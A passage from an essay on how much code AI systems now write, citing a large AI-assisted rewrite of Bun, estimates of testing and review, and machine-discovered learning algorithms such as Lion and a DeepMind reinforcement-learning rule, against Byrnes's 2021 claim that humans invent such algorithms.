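At Linux's average of 37 bytes per line, this is about 14 million binary digits a day, compared with about a thousand for Turing. He thought a billion digits might take 60 people 50 years. At Bun's pace, they would take about ten weeks. Turing's objection to programming a mind directly was the labour involved, so machines may have removed it. But Sumner had a working program to translate, and Cyc's developers found that deciding what to write was much harder than writing it.

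A program that compiles can still be wrong. A translation is easier to check than a new program because its behavior can be compared with the old version's, but tests compare only the cases they contain. Daily use can reveal bugs that the tests miss. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and inferred that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. If a million of them used it for an hour a day, they would accumulate about 14,000 years of running time in four months. A bug that appears once in 5,000 years of running time would have appeared about three times by then, if it was in a part of Bun that Claude Code uses, although users might not have reported it.

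Hardly anyone can have read all of the new code. A careful reviewer gets through perhaps 200 lines an hour, so half a million lines would take more than a year of full-time work. Code like this is mostly unread, which is a loss compared with a program whose authors remember why they wrote it. But when something goes wrong, people can read the relevant part. They can't yet do this with most of what is inside the model that wrote the code.

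### Learning algorithms that nobody invented

In 2021, Byrnes claimed in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. He said he knew of no automatic search that had led to state-of-the-art results by designing one from scratch.

That claim is weaker now. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, published Lion, a rule for updating a network's parameters that an evolutionary search had found. The search started from a human-designed rule and altered its program step by step. The researchers then removed the parts of the winning program that did nothing, leaving a few lines that anyone in the field can read.

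In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had used search to find a reinforcement learning rule. Agents using the rule played Atari video games, and a second layer of training adjusted the rule so that the agents learned better. The resulting rule outperformed the existing human-designed rules on those games and also beat several leading algorithms on tasks not used in the search.

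Byrnes mainly objected that each trial in such a search takes so long. The DeepMind team avoided much of that delay by using games, which run quickly, and gradients, which provide far more information from each trial than selecting the best candidate would. People also wrote the second layer of training and decided what kinds of prediction an agent could make. Byrnes could fairly say that the search filled in a framework that people had designed, but it filled in much more than a few settings.

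Lion is a short program that someone could have written by hand, and engineers can work out why it succeeds and adapt it. DeepMind's rule is a neural network, so if it makes an agent learn something badly, there is again no line of code to correct. This time the fault is in the learning algorithm, the part that Byrnes expected people to understand.
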